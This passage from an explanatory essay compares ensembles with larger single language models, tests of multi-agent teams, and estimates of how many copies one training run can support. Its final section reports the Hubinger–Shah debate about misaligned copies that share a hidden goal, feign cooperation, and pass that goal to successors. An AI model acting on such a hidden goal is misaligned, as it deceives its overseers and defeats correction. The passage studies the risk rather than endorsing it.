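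However, Yang, Miao and Bordelon used no weight decay in these comparisons, so the single models had little protection from overfitting except early stopping. Kim and colleagues found that weight decay alone could improve single models by about 0.3 nats on scarce text. Against well-regularised single models, the ensembles would probably lose some of their lead, but perhaps not all of it, since Kim and colleagues' ensembles still led after both sides had been tuned. Neither group measured that remaining lead at equal compute.

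The experiments were also very small. The largest single model had 680 million parameters, and 100 million tokens is 1/14,000 of the text used to train Chinchilla in 2022. It's hard to know how much of a 0.12-to-0.20-nat advantage would remain at commercial scale. That depends on how fast the spread shrinks as models grow, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured (see the next section).

### Combining finished models

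Most people who want an ensemble can't afford to train one, but they can download models that others have trained. These differ in architecture, training text and method as well as random seed, so one might expect them to share fewer errors than models that differ only in seed.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, tried to work out how much such combinations could achieve. They measured the losses of 71 open models on a set of texts and fitted curves for loss against total parameters, P, in billions:

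best single model: L = 1.11/P^0.358 + 2.21

best combination: L = 2.02/P^0.350 + 1.25

The constant at the end is the loss floor, which the curve approaches as P grows. Lu and colleagues conclude that collaboration lowers the floor by 43%. But the 1.25 is the loss of an assumed *oracle*, not of a system they built. The oracle looks at how well every model predicted a text and counts only the lowest loss. A real system can't do this because it has to make its prediction before it sees the answer.

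An oracle that chooses the best model after seeing the answer can make a collection of models look better than any possible predictor. For example, suppose one model always gives heads a probability of 0.9 on a fair coin toss, and another always gives tails 0.9. The oracle's loss is 0.11 nats however the coin lands, although no forecaster who can't see the outcome can average less than 0.69. Lu and colleagues' oracle picks one model for a whole text, which leaves less room for luck than picking one for every token, but it still needs the answer to choose. They describe the result as a bound on what collaboration could achieve and say that no practical system corresponds to it.

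Adding a model to the pool can also never raise the oracle's loss, however bad the model is. With only two models to choose from, the floor was 2.04 for pairs from different families. For pairs from the same family it was 2.23, no better than the 2.21 for single models. This is some evidence that different developers' models have complementary strengths, but it doesn't show that anyone can exploit those strengths.

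Experiments with real combinations have been less encouraging. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea. In its system, several models answer a question, and further models read all the answers and write improved ones. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers with reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%.

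Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether the variety of models was responsible. They used six open models that scored between 25% and 53% on the same test on their own. A two-layer mixture of all six scored 59.1%. When the same aggregator instead merged six answers from the best model, a method they called Self-MoA, the score was 65.7%.

The spread identity suggests why, although it applies to averaged probabilities, not merged answers. Adding a different model increases disagreement, but a weaker one also lowers average quality. In Li and colleagues' experiments on general knowledge, code and mathematics, both quality and diversity helped, and quality mattered more on all three tests. When they had already merged 30 answers from one model, adding a second model of similar ability raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5 points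 weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had three small open models vote on answers to questions from seven tests. Two agents with different models and different instructions scored 67.7%, against 65.3% for sixteen identical agents. Adding identical agents helped little after about the fourth, because they kept repeating the same reasoning. But the 65.3% is an average over teams built from each of the three models. Someone choosing a system would compare the mixed team with a team built from the best model, which Li and colleagues' work suggests is much harder to beat.

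A larger test with newer models supports Li and colleagues. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined up to 23 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, to answer three sets of hard science questions. They tried sending each question to the most suitable model, taking a majority vote, and asking another model to judge the answers, as well as eight ways of choosing which models to include. With an oracle picking the right answer, larger pools always looked better. In practice, adding models usually made the combined result worse than that of the best model in the pool.

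Sampling several answers from one model did help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the best single model got 29.4% right with one answer and 32.2% with a majority vote over five. When a judge chose among a model's five answers, the best result was 36.5%. Most of the few mixed groups that beat their best member combined models from a single family, such as Google's Gemma 4. Marjanović and colleagues used simple ways of combining answers and gave the models no tools, and they expect that better methods could still make mixed groups worthwhile.

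These failures are only weak evidence against training an ensemble from scratch. The developer makes the members of such an ensemble about equally good, and the software averages their full probabilities for every token. A pool of downloaded models usually has one that is clearly best, and a vote counts the weaker models' answers as much as that model's.

### Many specialised systems

Another argument for having many models is that each can do the work it is best at, without any averaging of their outputs. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made this argument at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler questioned the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that can do everything and pursues goals of its own. Companies develop AI to perform particular tasks, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and each task has a limited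 scope and budget. Developing new AI systems is itself a set of such tasks, so AI can gradually automate it. The result would be what Drexler called *Comprehensive AI Services*, a growing collection of systems that would be generally intelligent even if no single system was. Together they could do any task, including building systems for tasks that none of them could do yet.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, updates this picture for agents built on language models. Their *patchwork AGI* hypothesis is that general ability appears in a network of agents with complementary skills and tools before any one agent has it. Part of their argument is that the most capable general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses have a reason to use cheaper specialists and to build the software that passes work between them.

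Specialist models are not always better at their own work. In Li and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics got 69.6% of competition problems right, against 53.8% for a general model of the same size from the same company. But Marjanović and colleagues found that versions of Llama 3.1 8B specialised in physics and chemistry did worse than the ordinary version, even in their own subjects. A specialist model's developer has to add a lot of useful training without damaging the model's existing knowledge, while general models keep improving.

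The system also has to pick the right specialist for each question. Li and colleagues mixed questions on general knowledge, code and mathematics, and tested three models that were each best at one of these subjects. When they specified which model to use for each kind of question, the system scored 62.7%. The best mixture without that information scored 60.0%, barely more than the 59.7% from repeatedly sampling the best all-round model. Three such different subjects should be easy to tell apart, but real work often crosses subjects. The routing systems that Marjanović and colleagues tested rarely beat the best single model.

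Drexler's argument doesn't depend on each service having its own parameters. A network of narrow agents could consist of copies of one model, as in Moonshot's Agent Swarm, which runs many instances of Kimi K2.5 as a team.

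## The size at which an ensemble overtakes a single model

With twice the compute, a developer can train a model of twice the size on the same text, or train a second model of the original size and average their outputs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how fast the gain from each option shrinks as models grow, to find the size at which the second option becomes better.

### How fast disagreement shrinks

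The team needed models that differ only by chance, so it used Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, public families of language models whose developers trained many of the sizes several times with different random seeds. These repeated runs cover sizes from 7 million to 9.7 billion parameters. The team also tested five pairs of a Qwen2.5 and a Qwen3 model of similar size, and trained its own small character-level models. It tested the public models on web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce the chance that they had seen the text in training. The families split text into tokens differently, so the team reports losses per byte. For Pythia, one token is about 4.7 bytes.

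Averaging two models removes only about half of the error that a very large ensemble would remove, so the team scaled up each measured spread to estimate the spread of a very large ensemble. It found that this falls with size as

spread = cN^−γ

where N is the size of each model in billions of parameters and c is the spread at one billion. The exponent γ was between 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the family. At 0.15, doubling the size of the models removes only about 10% of their spread.

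The error that averaging can't remove shrank faster than the spread in all six families, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33. The largest Delphi models are 22 times the size of the smallest and were trained on far more text. Their spread was 48% lower and their remaining error about 64% lower. Only the 64% figure depends on an estimate of the irreducible loss.

Difficult tokens seem to be part of the reason. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by how uncertain a reference model was about them. Larger Pythia models soon agreed on the easy tokens but kept disagreeing about the hard ones. It is unknown why this produces such a regular curve.

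Spread therefore makes up a growing but still modest share of the reducible loss. The fitted curves, extended to a trillion parameters, imply that even an unlimited ensemble would remove only 13% to 33% of that loss.

### Where the two gains cross

Compare two models of N billion parameters with one model of 2N billion, all trained on the same D tokens. Both options take the same compute to train and to run. In the Chinchilla formula, each small model's loss includes a size term aN^−α, where a is now the value of that term at one billion parameters. For the larger model the term is a(2N)^−α, so doubling the size lowers the loss by

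a(1 − 2^−α)N^−α

The irreducible loss and the data term are the same on both sides and cancel out. Averaging the two small models lowers the loss by half of the full spread:

(c/2)N^−γ

The pair wins if this is the larger gain. Rearranging gives the size above which that happens:

N* = [a(1 − 2^−α) / (c/2)]^(1/(α−γ))

Such a size always exists if γ is smaller than α. For illustration, take α = 0.34, as in the Chinchilla formula, γ = 0.15, a = 0.3 and c = 0.1. The gains, in nats per token, are:

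| Parameters in each small model | Gain from doubling the size | Gain from averaging two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| 10 billion | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| 100 billion | 0.013 | 0.025 |

In this example, the threshold is about 3.4 billion parameters per small model. It depends on a and c only through their ratio, which is 3. If the ratio were 6, the threshold would be about 130 billion.

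The threshold moves so far because the formula raises the ratio to the power 1/(0.34 − 0.15), or about 5.3. Doubling the ratio multiplies the threshold by 38. Changing γ also matters, especially when the ratio is high:

| γ | a/c = 3 | a/c = 6 | a/c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.6 billion | 47 billion | 250 billion |
| 0.15 | 3.4 billion | 130 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 0.20 | 5.2 billion | 740 billion | 13 trillion |

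All these values of γ are within the measured range, and the estimate for one model family can change a lot depending on which sizes are included. For Pythia, it is 0.138 with all five sizes and 0.200 without the two smallest.

The ratio is no easier to estimate. The Chinchilla formula gives a size term of about 0.35 nats per token at one billion parameters, and Pythia's spread at that size is about 0.13, for a ratio of 2.8. But those figures come from different models and different text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted both curves to Pythia and got a crossover between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. The whole range comes from uncertainty about the irreducible loss, which they put between 0.26 and 0.33 nats per byte. At their central estimate, Pythia's loss exponent is 0.191 and its spread exponent is 0.138, so close that doubling the ratio would multiply the crossover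 size by almost half a million.

The two curves also can't both hold indefinitely. The spread is part of the reducible loss, but it falls more slowly, so if both trends continued it would eventually exceed that loss. The team therefore tried a version in which the spread and the remaining error each follow their own curve and add up to the reducible loss. This version fits the existing models about equally well. It still has a crossover, because doubling a model's size removes about 10% of the spread, while averaging two models removes 50%.

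### When the larger model also gets more text

By the Chinchilla rule, a developer with twice the compute should instead train a model with about 1.41 times the parameters on 1.41 times the tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore also compare a pair of compute-optimal models with one compute-optimal model trained with the same total compute.

They assume that loss falls equally fast with size and with data. The size and data terms of a compute-optimal model are then equal, and the larger model reduces both. Its gain is 2a(1 − 2^(−α/2))N^−α, which gives a higher threshold:

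N* = [2a(1 − 2^(−α/2)) / (c/2)]^(1/(α−γ))

With the same α and γ as before, the threshold rises from 3.4 to 4.6 billion parameters if a/c is 3, and from 130 to 175 billion if a/c is 6. This change is small compared with the uncertainty in a/c. The pair would also take 41% more compute to run.

Fits to DataDecide models trained on C4, a collection of web text, suggest that an ensemble overtakes a single model with equal training compute when each member has between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters. Today's leading models could easily fall in that range. However, the DataDecide models were deliberately trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so this is only a rough guide to the compute-optimal case.

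An ensemble of three overtakes a pair at a much larger size than a pair overtakes a single model. For the same DataDecide models, this happens somewhere between 1.3 trillion and 620 trillion parameters per member. So even if a pair now beats a single model, that wouldn't justify training an ensemble of ten.

### What the tests found

The gap between ensembles and larger single models generally narrowed with size, as the curves predict, but most ensembles still did worse. The trend is clear in the character-level models, which were all trained on the same amount of text. Interpolating between the single models' losses gives a rough estimate of the loss for a model twice the size. A pair of models with 0.86 million parameters each was about 0.045 nats per byte worse than this estimate. The gap was about 0.022 for pairs of 21-million-parameter models and about 0.014 for pairs of 51-million-parameter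 models.

One pair of 371-million-parameter models in the DataDecide family did catch up, with a combined loss of 0.5594 nats per byte. A single model with 759 million parameters, trained on the same amount of text as each member of the pair, had a higher loss of 0.5650. But a single model with 598 million parameters, trained on about a quarter more text, matched the pair's loss using almost exactly the same training compute. These were all saved versions from existing runs, and nobody had matched the single models' training schedules to these budgets, which may have made the pair look better by comparison.

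Ensembles did better on unfamiliar material. The team tested models on chess games, folk tunes in a text notation, chemical formulas written as strings, and computer-checkable proofs. The spread on this material was sometimes several times as large as on web text, and many ensembles beat the larger single model. This can happen because, in the formula, doubling c with everything else fixed lowers the threshold by a factor of 38.

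This seems to conflict with earlier work. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that an ensemble's performance on familiar data closely predicted its performance on unfamiliar data, and that being an ensemble added no further robustness. The language-model result is based on 32 passages for each kind of material, so it needs repeating with more text.

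### Why other studies reached different answers

Much of the disagreement about ensembles arises because studies hold different resources fixed. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) fixed the total number of parameters in image classifiers and found that, above a certain budget, several thin networks beat one wide one. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, sixteen thin networks got 82.5% right and a single wide network of the same total size got 80.6%. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found the same advantage even at budgets below the networks' standard size. But *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024), which also fixed total parameters, found that ensembles and single networks perform about equally well.

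| Work | What it holds fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues | Total features and training examples, with tuned regularisation | One model always wins |
| *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* | Total parameters | About equal |
| Chirkova and colleagues | Total parameters | Several networks win above a certain budget |
| Kim and colleagues | Text, with unlimited compute | Ensembles win if their members are large enough |
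| Yang and colleagues | Text, number of passes over it, and total parameters | Ensembles win |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Total parameters and text per model, or total compute | One model usually wins, by less as size grows |

The crossover happens at a smaller model size when text is scarce. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the part of a single model's loss that depended on size fell roughly as 1/N, much faster than in the Chinchilla formula, so the loss quickly approached its limit. By their fitted curves, doubling the size of a 300-million-parameter model would lower its loss by about 0.09 nats, while averaging two models of the original size would lower it by about 0.12. For ensembles with unlimited members, the crossover was between 150 million and 300 million parameters per member, far below any estimate for models with plenty of new text.

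The random-feature theorem is harder to reconcile, because it fixes the same things as the comparison between two models and one of twice the size, yet the ensemble does not overtake the single model at any size. The results differ because doubling the size at constant bias cuts the individual part of the error by more than half in the theorem's models, but by only about 10% in language models.

The threshold is therefore γ = 1. Above it, averaging two models can never reduce error as much as doubling the size of one. At exactly 1, both remove half of the individual error, which is close to the case in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, where variance is inversely proportional to size. The measured values for language models are far below 1. This may be because of feature learning, which Ruben and colleagues expected to explain any exception to their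 theorem, or partly because of poor tuning.

In the study by Lu and colleagues, the curves for single models and combinations cross at less than one billion total parameters, but only because the combinations rely on an oracle, so the study doesn't belong in this comparison.

### Why cheap variants are poor substitutes

A cheaper way to get several models is to split one partway through its training. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this, the share of the spread lost, compared with fully separate runs, was approximately

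0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Sharing the first tenth of training removes about 31% of the spread, roughly half of the 63% lost by sharing half the run. The compute savings are much smaller, because each model still has to complete the rest of its training. For a pair, sharing half the run saves a quarter of the compute. If c falls by 63% in the first formula, the threshold rises from 3.4 billion parameters to about 630 billion, before counting that saving.

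The formula fails near the end of training, where it implies that two identical models would still have 14% of the spread. It may also underestimate the spread among large models. When models shared five eighths of their training, the smallest kept 28% of the spread and the largest, with 170 million parameters, kept 38%.

Light fine-tuning does even worse. Pairs of LoRA variants had 9% to 18% of the spread of separate models. At every size tested, their combined predictions were also worse than those of one model that had finished its ordinary training.

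The team then tried to create disagreement by rewarding a late-splitting model for differing from its sibling. At the strongest setting, the spread more than doubled, but the models' individual predictions worsened by almost as much as the spread grew, and in one case by more. The combined loss barely changed.

### What would settle the question

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call for larger ensembles whose members differ only in their random seeds. A laboratory could test the crossover directly by training two models of 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens each, with different seeds and data orders, and comparing the pair with two single models. One would have 200 billion parameters and train on the same text, and the other would have 141 billion and train on 2.8 trillion tokens. Each single model would take as much compute as the pair, and every run should have a training schedule that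 matches its length. The whole experiment would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ ceiling reported for most of the Claude models of 2026.

Comparing the losses directly would remove the need to know the irreducible loss, which is the biggest source of uncertainty. With the illustrative values above, the pair's loss would be about 0.011 nats lower than the 141-billion-parameter model's if a/c is 3, and about 0.001 higher if it is 6. Chance differences between training runs could hide gaps that small, so a comparison at one size might not be enough. Repeating it at 10 billion and 30 billion parameters would show whether the gap closes as the models grow, and would add only about a tenth to the cost.

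A laboratory that already has a large model and a reliable scaling law could learn much about where an ensemble overtakes a single model from one extra run. Training the same model again with a new seed would show how much models of that size vary, and the scaling law would predict the gain from using the same compute to train a larger model instead.

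## How one training run becomes a population of copies

Whichever method they choose, developers train the system once and can then run as many copies as the available chips allow. We can estimate that number with the usual rules of thumb for compute.

### From training tokens to copies

Training a model takes about 6ND operations and generating one token takes about 2N. The compute that trained a model could therefore generate

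6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens, or three for every token of training text. The model's size cancels out, because a model with twice the parameters takes twice as much compute per token both to train and to run. The same goes for an ensemble whose members each train on D tokens, since every added member raises both costs equally.

Training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 45 trillion tokens with it. A copy that produces 50 tokens a second without a pause produces about 1.6 billion a year, so that compute would keep about 28,500 copies running for a year.

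The number that can run at once depends on how long the training took:

copies at once = 3D / (training time × tokens per second per copy)

A cluster that trained the model in three months could run about 114,000 copies of it, and one large enough to train it in a week could run about 1.5 million. Forecasters use the term *compute overhang* for hardware that already exists when a capable model first appears and can run many copies of it. In extreme versions of the idea, a million human-level AI workers start on the day training ends.

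### What the estimate leaves out

Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, but the formula assumes they are equally efficient. In training, a chip can process thousands of tokens of known text at once. In generation, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for every step. Engineers run many conversations side by side so that they share each fetch, but each conversation also needs memory for its own intermediate results, which grow with its context. With long contexts, memory becomes the bottleneck and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

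In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) assumed that OpenAI's chips reach 5% to 30% of their peak speed when running models. If a cluster reached 40% in training and 10% when running the model, the number of copies would fall from 114,000 to 28,500.

Those copies complete fewer tasks when each task requires long reasoning. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that using more compute per task lowers the number of copies a developer can run when a new model is ready. If a task takes a hundred times as many tokens, the same chips finish 1% as many tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. At that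 rate, 45 trillion tokens would be enough for at most 1.5 million such exercises, or about 15,000 years of expert work.

Reinforcement learning raises the estimate, because 6ND covers only pre-training. If it used as much compute as pre-training, the whole run's compute would be enough to run 57,000 copies for a year instead of 28,500. But if it also took another three months on the same cluster, the cluster could still run only 114,000 copies at once.

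A developer can also run copies on computers outside the training cluster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A company whose model could do most remote jobs could earn money by running copies on rented chips, so it could outbid most other customers for them. A company or government worried about theft might keep the model on its own machines, but perhaps not for long. The size of the training cluster is therefore a better guide to the number of copies in the first few months than to the eventual number.

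Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, the same money would buy about 13 times as much work of the same quality a year later.

### Why published estimates differ

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a much larger estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He assumed that training the model would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.

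Most of the gap between 300 million and 28,500 comes from the amount of computation assumed for training. A model with a trillion parameters would need 10¹⁴ operations a second to run at 50 tokens a second. Training that model with 10³⁰ operations would take about 170,000 trillion tokens, roughly 11,000 times as many as in the worked example. Karnofsky took the inputs from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and presented the result as a simplified example for around 2036.

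By Karnofsky's method, the compute used for a training run of 10²⁶ operations could run only about 32,000 copies for a year. Anthropic has given that figure of 10²⁶ as the upper limit for most of its 2026 Claude models, though they may be less capable than the model Karnofsky had in mind, which could do anything a person working remotely could do. Running hundreds of millions of copies on the compute from one training run would require either a far larger training run or a model that needs far less compute per copy.

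In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats an earlier prediction that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. The prediction relies on projected cluster sizes for about 2027. Amodei also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, but that number is part of a thought experiment about national security, not a calculated estimate.

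Denain and colleagues started from the chips that OpenAI used to serve customers in 2025, which they estimated could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. They then tried several ways of counting workers:

- A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which makes OpenAI's output equal to 80 million people.
- GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which brings the number down to between 2.4 million and 24 million.
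- Dividing the chips' computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, 10¹⁵ operations a second, gives only about 100,000.

Their overall estimate from the first two methods was 7 million, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million. It applies only to tasks that AI could already do.

19 trillion tokens a day would keep about 4.4 million copies running at 50 tokens a second each. So "millions of instances" was already plausible in 2025 if a company used all its chips. It is a much stronger claim if the copies must all run on one training cluster, or if each must be able to replace a professional.

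Reports from 2026 give a better idea of how many copies work together on one problem. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) says the successful group had around 10,000 concurrent agents and took about 88 hours. The work on this problem used about 130 billion output tokens. If 10,000 agents ran throughout, each averaged about 41 tokens a second, close to the 50 assumed above.

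The effort was small next to a training run. The 45 trillion tokens in the worked example would be enough for about 350 like it. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they tried. The programmer Simon Willison priced those tokens at $15 million at public rates for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose costs are unknown, but OpenAI executives also put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

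| Estimate or report | Compute counted | What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | One training run on 15 trillion tokens | A copy producing 50 tokens a second | 28,500 for a year |
| Karnofsky | One training run of 10³⁰ operations | A copy using 10¹⁴ operations a second | About 300 million for a year |
| Amodei | Training resources of about 2027 | An instance at 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions at once |
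| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's chips for serving models in 2025 | A human working day | 7 million |
| OpenAI | Chips assigned to one problem in 2026 | A running agent | About 10,000 at once |

### What copies can do that separate models can't

A developer that improves a model can improve every copy at once by sending the new parameters to all the servers. OpenAI did this during the Navier–Stokes work, when it switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model. An update computed for one model won't work on a separately trained one, because parameters in the same position have different functions in the two networks. A developer with five separate models would have to train each one on any new material.

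Denain and colleagues point out that millions of digital workers could gain knowledge much faster than people if they shared what they learned on the job. Simply adding up every copy's changes can fail, because training on one task can damage performance on another. Averaging worked for the eight Llama models described earlier, but they had all been trained on the same mathematical text. A more practical scheme is to collect the most useful experience from all the copies, train one model on it centrally, and distribute the result to the copies. A mistake in that training would also reach every copy.

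Copies are also quick to reassign. OpenAI first set its agents to work on several open problems. After about 100 of them had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes. A company with separate specialist models would need to train its spare chemistry models further to turn them into mathematics specialists.

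One copy can take over another's work in full. The first copy's working state consists of its context and the intermediate results it has computed from that context. Any copy with the same parameters can load both and continue from the same point, and ten copies can load them and each try a different continuation. A separately trained model can read the text in the context, but it may understand it differently and can't use the intermediate results.

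One copy can hand over all its work to another, but a single copy can't take in the complete work of thousands because its context is limited. OpenAI instead used its Codex tool to condense the most useful insights from each group of agents and put them into prompts for further work.

### When more copies help

More copies help most when a problem allows many attempts and a correct answer is easy to recognise. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a solution. Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can check a proof. But copies have the same blind spots, so their attempts are not independent. And if the model has no chance of solving a problem, more copies won't help. OpenAI used a stronger model as well as many agents and reported no comparison with a smaller group, so its results don't show how much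 the number of agents contributed.

Adding copies does little to speed up steps that have to happen in order. If a tenth of a job is sequential, even an unlimited number of copies can't finish it more than ten times as fast as one copy could, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Other bottlenecks have a similar effect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because researchers also need compute for experiments.

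*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with matched computing budgets. Teams did best at financial analysis, where a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time on average and a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time. The coordinator could have one agent study company filings while others looked at regulatory news and business operations, then combine their findings.

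Teams did worst at planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. The single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the teams between 17.0% and 34.6%. To build a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent. The team spent much of its budget on messages.

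Across all tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in new cases and the AI models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

Some of the gains reported for teams of agents come from the extra compute they use, not from working together. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies with 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer from one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also answer several times and pool the results. In one of the studies, single answers were right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five answers 74.7%. The debate also uses many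 more tokens than the vote. If prompts are as long as answers, two rounds among five agents use as many tokens as twenty separate answers.

Discussion can lower accuracy, because agents that are right may abandon their answers. Suppose that in each round, 30% of the agents that are wrong switch to the right answer and 10% of those that are right switch to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, so a group that starts at 60% improves and one that starts at 80% gets worse.

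Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that discussion can't add information about the answer if every agent starts with the same evidence. Discussion can still give the agents more time to think, but a single agent can use that time too. Teams have more to gain when each agent holds a different part of the evidence and they can combine the parts. In a test with evidence split this way, using one open-weight model, the debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four options.

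Coordination overhead also grows with the team. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) used a Kimi model to run teams of 1 to 32 agents that built web applications. Token use per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose. They call eight the efficient size, but token use per agent is a weak test of efficiency because it doesn't measure the quality of the software. Total token use kept rising as the team grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens.

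A team may still be the better choice when a single agent can't keep track of all the material. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. The single agents did as well or better, except when their ability to use their context was sufficiently impaired. Large projects can produce far more text than one copy can use well, so splitting them among many copies may help even when all the copies are equally capable.

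## Whether copies of a model share its goals

OpenAI could move its agents from one mathematical problem to another because they were all working for OpenAI. But many copies of a popular model work for different customers, who give them different instructions and sometimes further training. If the model is misaligned, all these copies may pursue the same unintended goal, or their goals may vary with each customer's instructions and training.

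### The argument that AIs will be aligned or misaligned together

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that the most advanced AI systems will probably be very similar, above all in whether they are aligned. The argument follows the choices that developers and their customers would face:

1. Because running the first advanced system takes so much less compute than training it, its developer will fine-tune copies for new jobs instead of training a new system for each.
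2. Most other organisations will buy or license the system, because training a rival would cost much more.
3. A few will compete anyway, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on another country's AI. A failed training run would be so expensive that they will copy the method that has already worked.
4. Developers will build later systems with the first one's help, or by fine-tuning it. If it is good at alignment work, its successors should be about as well aligned as it is. Developers who don't use it will still be using similar techniques.
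5. Training will eventually become cheap enough for smaller and more reckless groups, but by then the leading systems will be far ahead of theirs.

Hubinger concluded that aligned and misaligned advanced systems are unlikely to exist at the same time, so it is critical that the first one is aligned. The argument doesn't depend on sudden progress or a single dominant developer, because AIs that improve slowly and are run by many organisations could still be alike.

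The compute estimates in the previous section support the first step. The second step has held up less well, because by 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and others had each trained leading models. Much therefore depends on whether developers who use similar methods get similarly aligned models.

One commenter doubted that competitors would copy the whole method, since they might skimp on alignment work if it costs money and doesn't improve everyday performance. Hubinger replied that anyone building an AI will want it to be aligned, and that copying an existing alignment method is the easiest and least risky way to try.

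### Alike in what?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that people should always say in what respect they expect AI systems to be homogeneous. Shah expected them to have similar algorithms but very different fine-tuning data, because companies would adapt them to different tasks. If alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning, the cost of training is a reason to expect similar algorithms but not similar alignment. Shah still thought most systems would end up similarly aligned, but his reason was that people would try to align them.

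Hubinger answered that fine-tuning has only a limited effect, because a sufficiently general system can already do all the tasks its users need. In his view, fine-tuning or a clever prompt only points the system at one of those tasks and doesn't change its goal. Suppose a company trains a general model on tax cases to make it a tax adviser. If the model is really trying to do what people ask, it will now try to give good tax advice. If it has some other goal and cooperates only because that serves the goal, it will still have that goal after the training.

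Shah asked whether this was true of GPT-3 and, if not, what would change as models improved. Hubinger tentatively answered that later systems would be fairly coherent *mesa-optimisers*, trained systems that look for ways to achieve their own goal. Shah doubted that training would produce such systems. A model might instead have many separate habits, each appearing in certain contexts. Fine-tuning could then change some habits and leave others alone, and there would be no single motive for it to preserve.

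Shah also asked why *misaligned* goals in particular should match, since there are many ways to miss a target. Hubinger gave four reasons:

- Exact copies have whatever goal the original has.
- A misaligned system that helps build its successor can give it the same goal.
- Fine-tuning mostly preserves existing goals.
- Separate training runs that use the same process should produce similar substitutes for the intended goal, because training favours simple ones.

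Only the last reason applies to models that different developers train independently. Others in the discussion expected such models' goals to be more or less random.

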